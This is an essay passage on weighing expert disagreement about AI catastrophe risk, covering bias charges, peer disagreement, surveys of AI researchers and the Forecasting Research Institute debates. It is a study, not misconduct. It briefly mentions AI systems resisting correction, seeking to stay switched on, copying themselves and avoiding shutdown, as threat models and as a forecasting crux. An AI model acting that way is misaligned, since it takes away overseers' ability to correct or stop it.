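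People often dismiss an opinion as biased without checking whether the inference works. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, breaks this inference into steps. If someone is biased about a claim, that bias is evidence of unreliability, and unreliability is a reason to put less trust in the person's opinion of the claim. Ballantyne accepts the steps that follow from the bias. He thinks the difficulty is in showing that the person is biased, and he examines four ways of doing it.

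One way to argue that an expert is biased is to reason that I am right, so the expert is wrong, and since the expert is clever and well informed, the mistake must come from bias. Anyone could use this argument to dismiss any opponent, including people who know far more than they do. Dismissing LeCun purely because he puts the risk at 0.01% is the same mistake.

Another way to argue that someone is biased is to show that they have seen evidence that compels a particular answer and still reject it. Ballantyne's example is the Flat Earth Society, some of whose members know about the photographs from space. This is a fair reason to suspect bias, but it applies only when the evidence is overwhelming, and neither camp has evidence like that about AI catastrophe.

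It is most useful to identify a specific cause of bias. Ballantyne borrows an example in which you are at a school music contest and feel sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is right, because parents seldom judge their own children impartially. But if he is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouritism, you can't be so sure he is biased. Ballantyne calls this training an enlightening factor, and he argues that listeners need to look properly for such factors before calling someone biased.

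The charge that safety researchers exaggerate because their salaries depend on danger therefore rests on several claims, and each of them needs support:

- Money of this kind distorts judgements of this kind. The drug studies that Goldman cites make this plausible, though they concern experiments and not forecasts.
- This researcher's income really does depend on the answer. Many could find well-paid work building AI instead.
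- Nothing offsets the pressure. A researcher who has publicly lowered an estimate, or has worked on both sides of the dispute, is more like the father who is also a judge.
- The accuser has actually looked for such things.

Even when all four hold, the opinion only deserves less weight, as the earlier formula for bias shows.

The last of Ballantyne's four methods is to reason that one side must be biased and, since I know I'm not, it must be the other. Experiments on the bias blind spot, people's general tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves, make this hard to defend. The tendency arises partly because people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. Trying hard to be fair can make the problem worse, because people remember the effort and take it as proof that they succeeded. Observers who read and heard other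 people's accounts of what they were thinking still thought those people more biased than themselves.

Disagreement itself makes people suspect bias. In one study of American and Canadian students, those who disagreed with President Bush's decision to invade Iraq thought him more self-interested than those who agreed with it did. People also tend to think well of themselves. Ballantyne cites a survey in which 94% of college teachers rated their own work above average.

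Ballantyne compares someone who knows about the blind spot to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet. The pilot knows that thin air can impair her reasoning without her noticing, so she shouldn't trust her fuel calculation merely because it seems correct. She needs an oxygen detector, but no equally good detector exists for bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, yet people who try hard to do this sometimes end up more convinced that they were right.

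Learning about bias may make people worse at judging others. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* describes people who use what they have learned to attack anything they dislike, and notes that politically knowledgeable people are more prone to this because they have more knowledge to use.

### When both camps make the charge

Sceptics can argue that safety researchers have a stake in AI being dangerous, and people worried about the risk can argue that those who build AI have a stake in it being safe. Both may be right, so a forecaster who discounts only one side's views for bias can badly misjudge the risk.

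Suppose a forecaster starts with a credence of 5%, then hears one safety researcher call the risk high and one AI developer call it low. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the likelihood ratios are 4 and one quarter, so they cancel and the credence stays at 5%. The forecaster then decides that, half the time, the safety researcher would say "high risk" regardless of the evidence. This lowers the researcher's ratio to 1.5 and the credence to 1.9%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. If the forecaster applies the same discount to the developer, the developer's ratio rises to two-thirds and the credence returns to 5%.

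Discounting both sides equally still changes the forecast when one side has more experts. If three independent safety researchers say "high" and one developer says "low", the forecaster should move from 5% to 46% without any discount, but only to 11% if all four are biased half the time. Bias on both sides is therefore a reason to stay closer to one's own estimate and to spend more time on the arguments than on who makes them.

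Ballantyne concludes more generally that people should be less confident in their controversial views, because they can't explain away disagreement as often as they would like. He suggests that people need impersonal ways to judge bias, and gives the example of journal editors who withdraw from decisions in which they have a personal stake. A forecaster can do something similar by deciding how much to discount for bias before looking at the experts' names. For example, the forecaster could give half weight to anyone in either camp whose income depends on the answer. The forecaster's own reputation and friendships also count as possible sources of bias.

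### Statements against interest

When someone gives an answer that goes against their interests, bias is a poor explanation for it. Suppose an AI company employee would call the risk low half the time whatever the evidence, and otherwise judges as well as the researcher above. The employee will then say "high risk" 40% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 4, the same as for an unbiased person, so the forecaster moves from 5% to 17.4%. If the pressure had been toward "high", the same answer would have justified raising the forecast only to 7.3%.

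A statement against the speaker's own interest is usually worth about as much as the same statement from a neutral person with the same knowledge. It is worth more if fear of the consequences keeps people quiet until they have unusually good evidence. If employees would speak out 20% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 2% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10, and hearing them speak out raises a credence of about 5% to 34%.

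Coxon's resignation looks like a good example. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities, and he left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. He said the money hardly affected his decision because he thought the danger was so serious.

Giving up the shares is strong evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because someone who expects the world to end soon has less use for shares. He also gained overnight fame when the thread went viral. He had already chosen Anthropic for its attitude to safety, so he was not a sceptic whom the evidence had won over. His expertise is mainly in making models capable, and he had moved to safety research only a week before he resigned.

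Publicity also affects which employees outsiders hear about. Among thousands of employees, somebody will probably resign in alarm whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so a single resignation is weak evidence. The number of people who resign and what they report about the companies are more informative.

Some people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's risk estimate of more than 10% makes his own field, alignment research, seem more important, so the usual discount for field bias applies. But his admission that there is no plan deserves more weight, because it embarrasses his employer and reflects badly on his own team.

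Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect the company. Field bias would normally make a pioneer defend his invention, but Hinton, who had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, said that part of him regretted his life's work. He also said he had once thought it would be 30 to 50 years or more before AI might surpass people, and that he no longer thought so.

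But Hinton left Google at 75, after a long and successful career, so he gave up less than someone leaving at 27 would, and he didn't accuse the company of acting irresponsibly. Warning that one's invention could destroy humanity also makes the invention seem enormously important. His departure is good evidence that concern about AI isn't confined to people whose careers depend on it, but weaker evidence about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

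Safety researchers can also speak against their interests by concluding that the danger is small, since they may lose grants, colleagues and the sense that their work is vital. If they are as well informed as Coxon, their conclusion deserves as much weight as Coxon's warning. But people who reach that conclusion seldom announce it when they leave, so most well-known resignations come from people who are worried.

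## Opinions formed without hearing the other side

An expert with nothing to gain from either answer may still have heard only one side's arguments. Each camp in the AI dispute says this of the other, and many people treat it as a reason to ignore the other camp's estimates. Philosophers have written a great deal about how to respond to disagreement, but mostly about disagreement between people who already know each other's arguments.

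### Disagreement between people with the same evidence

Philosophers usually start their discussions of disagreement with epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to judge a question correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) retells David Christensen's example of friends who split a restaurant bill equally. Christensen works out in his head that each person owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

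Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this equal-weight view with an example. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you think the two of you are equally good at it. If you could be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you could be almost certain that you had the better record. You could then conclude that you were the better judge without finding out who won a single race. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that you should be only 50% confident when you disagree.

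Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal-weight view. In one example, the evidence supports a credence of 30%, but two peers misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. Splitting the difference would give them 80%, and Kelly finds it implausible that two mistakes in the same direction could make that reasonable. On his total-evidence view, people should weigh the evidence itself as well as each other's opinions. Critics reply that the agreement of two competent people is real evidence, even when it misleads. For example, a logician can reasonably trust a subtly flawed proof that a colleague has checked and approved.

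This dispute matters less to an outsider who can't judge the evidence. They have only the peers' opinions to go on, so they should do much the same thing under either view.

Both views, however, are about people who know the same things. Kelly (2006) defines peers partly as people who have "been exposed to the same evidence and arguments". Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, shows why this matters with an example of two people, Early and Late. Early hears a forecast of rain at six o'clock and goes to bed. Late hears it too, but stays up for a revised forecast of no rain. In the morning they disagree, and both are reasonable. Feldman finds it much harder to see how they could reasonably go on disagreeing once Late has told Early about the revision. Bergmann (2009), in *Rational disagreement after full disclosure*, uses "full disclosure" for the point at which each person has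 told the other all the relevant evidence they can think of. Unlike Feldman, he thinks both can still rationally disagree after it.

Feldman also imagines two detectives with different evidence about the same crime. To put numbers on the example, suppose either Lefty or Righty did it, and at first each is equally likely. One detective finds a witness whose statement is three times as probable if Lefty is guilty, and so puts Lefty's guilt at 75%. The other finds a fingerprint that is nine times as probable if Righty is guilty, and so puts Lefty's guilt at 10%. Neither has misread the evidence, but each has only half of it. If the two findings are independent, together they give odds of 3 × 1/9, or one third, which is a 25% chance that Lefty did it. An outsider might sensibly average the detectives' figures and say 42.5% if both had studied the same file, because then at least one of them would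 have misread it.

A forecaster assessing the AI dispute therefore needs to know which arguments each side has heard. If safety researchers know the sceptics' case but the sceptics don't know theirs, the safety researchers are in Late's position and their views deserve much more weight. If each camp knows mainly its own case, the camps are more like the two detectives, and averaging their estimates would be a mistake.

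Elga doesn't think people have to give equal weight to the view of every clever person who disagrees with them. He imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion because she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, such as souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Safety researchers and sceptics can discount each other for the same reason, since they disagree about the speed of progress, the effects of training and the competence of governments. A forecaster with no firm views on those questions can't discount either side on these grounds.

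### What AI researchers know about the case for concern

Field tried to measure how well AI experts know the ideas behind the case for concern. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Safety researchers were 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people. But every average rating Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths, so probably only seven answered the questions about their beliefs.

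Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
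| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(Field's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but more people than that had at least heard the name.)

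People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.05. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises.

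The few safety researchers could explain much of this correlation. They were about 8% of those who rated the statement, and their agreement with it averaged 1.57 out of 5, about 1.4 standard deviations below the academics' average of 3.27. If their familiarity with the term was also 1.5 standard deviations higher, which is a guess, this group alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15 (0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 1.5), even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among everyone else.

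Even without the safety researchers, people who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well were probably less likely to agree that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. With the researchers included, 15% of this group agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. The safety researchers' average rating is too low for any of them to have agreed, so leaving out seven of them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still only about half of 41%.

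Field also asked about four machine-learning terms. The safety researchers knew slightly less about these than the others did, especially about difficult topics such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Each group therefore knew less about the subject it didn't work on.

Many respondents also didn't fit neatly into either camp. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

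Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates then presented the main argument, that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the argument valid, while 40 never did.

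Of the 55 who accepted the argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. That implies roughly 53% of those who didn't know the term accepted the argument, compared with about 63% of those who did. These are high estimates, because they count anyone who ever called the argument valid, including people who also raised objections. But they suggest that ignorance wasn't the main reason these researchers were sceptical. Many remained unconvinced after hearing the case from someone who knew it well.

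The interviewees' objections were mostly reasonable first thoughts. Some said that developers would solve the problem in their normal work, or would test systems before releasing them. Others pointed out that people's goals also conflict and society survives. Gates had individually chosen five interviewees who had thought about alignment an unusual amount. A reply in the discussion of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes typical interviewees' arguments as generally less carefully thought through than those of these five. Five or six months after the interviews, 51% said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

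### The same charge against the concerned camp

Sceptics can reply that worried people don't know the best work on the other side. Someone could read Yudkowsky and Bostrom for years without having to answer Narayanan and Kapoor or the philosopher David Thorstad. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which gives society time to adapt, and that people can protect likely targets, such as computer networks, without having to make any AI's goals safe. Thorstad argues that AI systems won't easily make themselves vastly more intelligent, because good ideas become harder to find as research advances.

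Field's survey can't test whether safety researchers have engaged with the sceptics' arguments. All four of its safety terms come from the concerned camp's literature, and it had no question on whether safety researchers knew the sceptics' work. A matching survey could ask them to explain why slow adoption might limit the harm from a very capable system, or which assumptions about research progress an intelligence explosion needs. Until someone runs one, a forecaster shouldn't take the lack of embarrassing figures about safety researchers as a sign that they have engaged.

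Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, who are worried about AI risk, collected a long list of sceptical arguments from interviews, articles and papers, so they have clearly read many sceptics. But they sort the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that each one is a mistake. They also attribute the lack of urgency about AI to a lack of education, much as some sceptics attribute the worry to a misunderstanding of the technology.

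Some replies to sceptics do answer the objection. One sceptic compares worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reply is that researchers are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Other replies do little to answer the sceptics' arguments. Sceptics argue that a catastrophe requires many steps. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean answer that AI already does harm and that the right machine in the wrong hands is a disaster, but neither claim shows that all the steps are likely. Some sceptics expect AI to fail in small ways first, so that engineers can learn from the failures. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean answer that this isn't necessarily true and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. Prudence is a good reason to fund safety research even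 if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, so it gives little reason to think the chance is higher.

This is only one work, and others have engaged with sceptics more carefully. Yudkowsky debated Hanson at length in 2008, and Field drew the survey's statements from objections researchers raised in Gates's interviews. But someone can know the common objections without having answered the most careful ones, and on the evidence so far, neither camp can claim to be in Late's position.

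### Three explanations for the same correlation

Suppose people who know the safety literature are more worried. Reading it may have made them more worried, they may have read it because they were already worried, or some other trait may have caused both.

If worry leads researchers to read the safety literature, readers can be much more worried than non-readers even when the reading changes nobody's mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and half of them read the literature, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Then 56% of the 180 readers are worried, compared with 12% of the 820 non-readers.

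The third trait might be a taste for abstract argument. Field quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which draws on existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems that nobody has built. People who enjoy thought experiments will probably read more about AI safety and also find its arguments more convincing. This would explain why the most concerned respondents knew slightly less machine learning, although reading about AI safety may also have left them less time to study it.

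The three explanations call for different adjustments. If studying the arguments raises concern because they are good, a forecaster should expect sceptics to raise their estimates once they read them. If worry leads people to study the arguments, reading them would change sceptics' estimates little. If a taste for abstract argument causes both the study and the worry, the forecaster would need to know whether people with that taste are better at judging unprecedented risks, which nobody has measured.

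Even if studying the case for catastrophic AI risk makes people more concerned, that wouldn't show that the concern is right. Jurors who hear only the prosecution will become more confident that the defendant is guilty, even when the defendant is innocent. A fair test would have people study both cases. Randomly assigning what they read would at least separate the effect of reading from the choice to read. Field tried this with short extracts, which changed opinions little.

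The AI Impacts survey gives a rough idea of how much hearing the other side could change experts' estimates. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave median odds about 1.9 times as high as the whole sample's. If thinking about the subject caused the entire difference and would have the same effect on a sceptic who says 0.1%, that sceptic would move to about 0.2%. Some sceptics might move much further, since a median is a poor guide to individuals, but an average effect of this size would barely narrow the gap between the camps.

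### Knowing a term and knowing an argument

Field's survey measures familiarity with terms, but a person can know an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, but 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Some respondents who didn't know the term well must therefore have reached this view in another way.

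Researchers can use a method without knowing the technical term for it. About 26% of the academics said they had never heard of "empirical risk minimization", or had only heard the name. It means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which machine-learning researchers do all the time.

Someone may recognise "the alignment problem" from headlines and think it means that robots will come to hate people. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Safety researchers worry about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, which requires neither consciousness nor hatred. A respondent who dismisses the risk because they think the film version is the case for concern has rejected a different argument from the one safety researchers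 make.

Other answers to the same question were real objections. One person wrote that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI, and another that the danger comes from slow damage to society rather than from rogue machines. Both could be wrong, but they dispute premises that the case for concern needs, and they could do so without having heard of instrumental convergence. A forecaster should therefore judge whether experts have engaged with the argument by what they say about it, not by whether they use its vocabulary.

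### Rejecting an argument unread

It is sometimes reasonable to reject an argument without reading it. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine unread because the evidence against all such machines is overwhelming, but neither camp has evidence like that about AI catastrophe.

Being very confident doesn't always justify dismissing someone who disagrees. In another of Christensen's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also retells, you check a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery and find that it has lost. Your friend checks it too and shouts "I won!" You were extremely sure that the ticket had lost, but you shouldn't conclude that your friend is the one who made a mistake. Most of your confidence came from how rare winning tickets are, and a careful look at this one can outweigh that.

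Many sceptics are confident in the same way, because catastrophes on this scale are extremely rare and predictions of doom have usually been wrong. A careful study of AI could still outweigh both facts. The comparison favours the sceptics in one way, since a friend who adds badly will hardly ever reach the winning number by accident, whereas people who warn of disaster often raise false alarms.

There is a simple way to check whether someone's estimate is too confident for the amount they have read. A person's credence should already allow for what they might learn, so it should equal the average of the credences they might have after reading, weighted by how likely each one is. This sets a limit:

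chance that reading would persuade you ≤ your credence now / your credence if persuaded

Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance and hasn't read the case for concern. To be consistent, they can allow at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that reading it would raise their estimate to 10%. Such a low chance is hard to defend when serious colleagues have read it and ended up at 10% or more. Half of Gates's interviewees said a single conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though few can have changed their minds that much.

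The same limit applies at the other extreme. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe and hasn't read the sceptics can allow at most a one-in-500 chance that reading them would lower the estimate to 50%. Someone with a more moderate estimate, such as 5%, can think it quite possible that the other side's unread work would change their mind.

Feldman argues that "evidence of evidence is evidence". In his example, a detective with a strong file on one suspect should become less confident on learning that a colleague has an equally good file on the other, even before opening it. Similarly, an expert who knows that able people find the other side's case strong should allow for that before reading it. If experts have already done so, their not having read the case is less reason to discount their opinions.

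### What an unengaged opinion is still worth

Not having heard the other side, like bias, makes an expert's opinion weaker evidence, but the opinion is seldom worthless and still points in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If a sceptic who has studied both cases would say "low risk" 20% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing them say it lowers the forecast to 1.3%. A sceptic who hasn't heard the case for concern might say "low risk" 60% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 80% when it isn't, which would lower the forecast only to 3.8%.

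The opinion of an expert who has not engaged with the other side's arguments still deserves its usual weight on the expert's own subject, such as how models fail outside their training data. But a machine-learning researcher who gives an overall probability of catastrophe only to answer a survey question may have thought about it for just a few seconds, and the forecaster would do better to ignore that number.

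One advantage of opinions formed without hearing the other side is that they are more independent. People who have all read the same few books and essays may share whatever mistakes are in them. If a researcher who has never read them arrives at the same worry from their own work, that is better evidence than another reader's agreement, because the researcher can't have copied those mistakes. Similarly, if a safety researcher who has never read the sceptics finds from experiments that AI systems are easier to control than expected, that finding gives the sceptics independent support.

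### What each expert would think after hearing the other side

Discounting an opinion is a crude way to deal with missing evidence. Ideally, the forecaster would use the view each expert would hold after studying what they have missed. Elga describes this for someone who trusts an adviser's judgement but knows something the adviser doesn't. A weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but you have secretly seeded the clouds. You shouldn't believe 5%, and you shouldn't ignore her either. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the clouds. In symbols,

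P(claim, given that the adviser's credences are A) = A(claim, given X)

where P stands for your credences and X is the extra information that you have and the adviser lacks.

In the AI dispute, a sceptic may not have studied the best case for concern, and a worried expert may not have studied the best case against it. A forecaster can't know exactly how either would react to the missing argument, but can average over the possibilities. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% has a 10% chance of moving to 5% after studying the case for concern, and otherwise stays put. The sceptic's expected estimate is then about 0.6%. If a worried expert at 20% has the same 10% chance of being persuaded, and would fall to 1%, that expert's expected estimate is about 18%.

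The same chance of being persuaded multiplies the sceptic's estimate by six but lowers the worried expert's by only a tenth. An estimate of 0.1% leaves very little room for the possibility that the expert has missed something important, so a very low estimate depends more on having studied the other side than a moderate one does. The same is true of estimates very close to 100%, so this reasoning doesn't inherently favour worry.

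A forecaster who finds an argument convincing will tend to assume that any intelligent person who read it would be convinced too, and can easily go wrong by concluding that every expert who hasn't engaged with it would come to agree. Elga's rule is about how the adviser would respond, which may be quite different from how the forecaster did. He also warns that hardly anyone deserves such complete trust, so the result of this exercise should count as one estimate among several.

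The best way to guess how an expert would respond to the other side's arguments is to look at how similar experts responded after studying them. For a sceptical machine-learning researcher, these would be other machine-learning researchers who began as sceptics and then studied the safety literature thoroughly, including those who stayed unconvinced. It is much better, though, to put the two camps in touch, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

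A forecaster can test engagement more directly by asking whether an expert can state the other side's case to that side's satisfaction. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended doing this before criticising anyone. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the ideological Turing test, in which people write as if they held the opposing view and judges who do hold it try to pick them out.

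To pass, a sceptic would have to explain why an AI with a harmless-looking goal might resist correction, and why its makers might not notice the problem in testing. A story about machines becoming conscious and turning evil would fail. A worried expert would have to explain how Narayanan and Kapoor can expect AI to become very capable and still think that society will cope, and would fail by saying that the two don't believe in progress.

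The test has limits. A good mimic can pass without having thought about whether the argument is true, and some people will never accept an opponent's summary, however fair. Neither camp has a single agreed case, so a sceptic could describe Yudkowsky's argument perfectly and still misrepresent Bengio's. An expert who passes can still be wrong, but they have at least considered the case they reject, and their estimate already takes it into account. If a sceptic who passes puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried expert who passes puts it at 20%, a forecaster has no reason to raise the first figure or lower the second to correct for arguments the expert hasn't considered.

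## What happened when the two camps were made to debate

If people disagree about AI catastrophe because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long and well-run debate should bring their estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute organised two such debates, a large one in 2022 and a much more intensive one in 2023, but neither changed many minds.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

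The organisers could not reward correct predictions of human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the reward. Instead, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts of nearer events and for written reasons that persuaded others. On the long-range questions, they could earn it by predicting other participants' answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

At the end of the debate, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% among domain experts and 9% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive don't explain much of the gap. When superforecasters assumed that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median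 for extinction by AI rose only to 1%, compared with the 3% that AI experts gave without that assumption.

The tournament was a poor test of engagement, though. Participants had to spread their discussions over 59 questions, and AI was only one of several subjects. They argued mostly in comment threads, in teams of about a dozen people with near-anonymous usernames, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, admitted afterwards that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, and so hadn't prepared an answer for them.

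Critics also suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a recently seen number. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. Such effects can be strong. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and about 1 in 15 million when it used odds. The two versions also gave different examples of other risks, so the switch to odds may not explain the whole difference.

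An employee of the institute replied that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to small probabilities should be less easily swayed than the public. That is plausible, but nobody measured it. Anchoring casts more doubt on the level of the estimates than on the gap between the groups, because both groups saw the same list. Anchoring could even have made the gap look too small. One participant, who put extinction by AI at 22%, thought that others had treated a published estimate of 10% as the extreme position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

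### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

The second project dealt only with AI and ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must represent each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The journal Risk Analysis published the study in December 2025 as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

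The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had taken part in the tournament and put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

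Before the debate, the sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind. Everyone argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, usually with a moderator, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

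| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptical, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, but that is a relative increase of 20%, which log-odds take into account. In log-odds, the gap fell from 5.81 to 5.34, or by about 8%. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

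Even this small convergence came only partly from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and they could have learned this from the news without the debate. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had come to think AI was more likely to take control without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typo.

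### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. The most relevant here is that the groups hadn't engaged with or didn't understand each other. The researchers describe the evidence against this explanation as "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion.

The main evidence is a survey at the end, which asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two camps gave largely the same lists. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported that concerned participants think alignment is an unsolved technical problem, that progress has been faster than expected, and that competition discourages caution.

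The match wasn't perfect. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first item, the argument that humanity's survival also needs many things to go right. The sceptics instead gave more weight to the argument that such a danger deserves precautions even if it is unlikely, which the concerned group hardly used. Some participants on each side also complained that the other side misunderstood them.

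Listing an opponent's arguments is easier than passing Caplan's ideological Turing test. But if ignorance of the main arguments were keeping the camps a factor of 300 apart, 80 hours should have visibly narrowed the gap. The evidence against that explanation seems moderate, and it is stronger for the sceptics than for the concerned group. The organisers gave the sceptics a reading list and specialists to question, but gave the concerned group nothing equivalent on the sceptical literature. The project was therefore a much better test of whether learning the case for concern changes sceptics' minds than of whether learning the case against it changes the minds of worried people.

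One reader went further and argued that if a long argument fails to move clever people with excellent forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. This has some force, but the organisers had chosen people who still put the risk below 1% after the tournament, where they had already met some of these arguments. Suppose a group chosen this way would stay unmoved 80% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 95% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, and a forecaster at 5% should go down to 4.2%.

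### Looking for a question that would settle it

The groups may disagree about what will happen in the next few years, in which case events will soon settle the matter. To find out, the participants and organisers looked for cruxes, which in this project were mostly questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For every question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did.

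The researchers scored the questions in two ways. The value of information is how much someone expects the answer to change their own estimate. An event that would transform a person's view scores low if that person thinks it will almost certainly not happen. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. In simplified form,

expected gap = c × (gap if the event happens) + (1 − c) × (gap if it doesn't)

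where c is the chance of the event. The researchers' own version compares forecasts on a logarithmic scale, because they regard a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as often more important than one from 15% to 18%.

Resolving an ideal crux would remove nearly all the disagreement. In the researchers' example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk of extinction.

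No question came close to that. The best was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The researchers illustrate the score with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk estimate now | Estimate if they do | Estimate if they don't |
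|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptical) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
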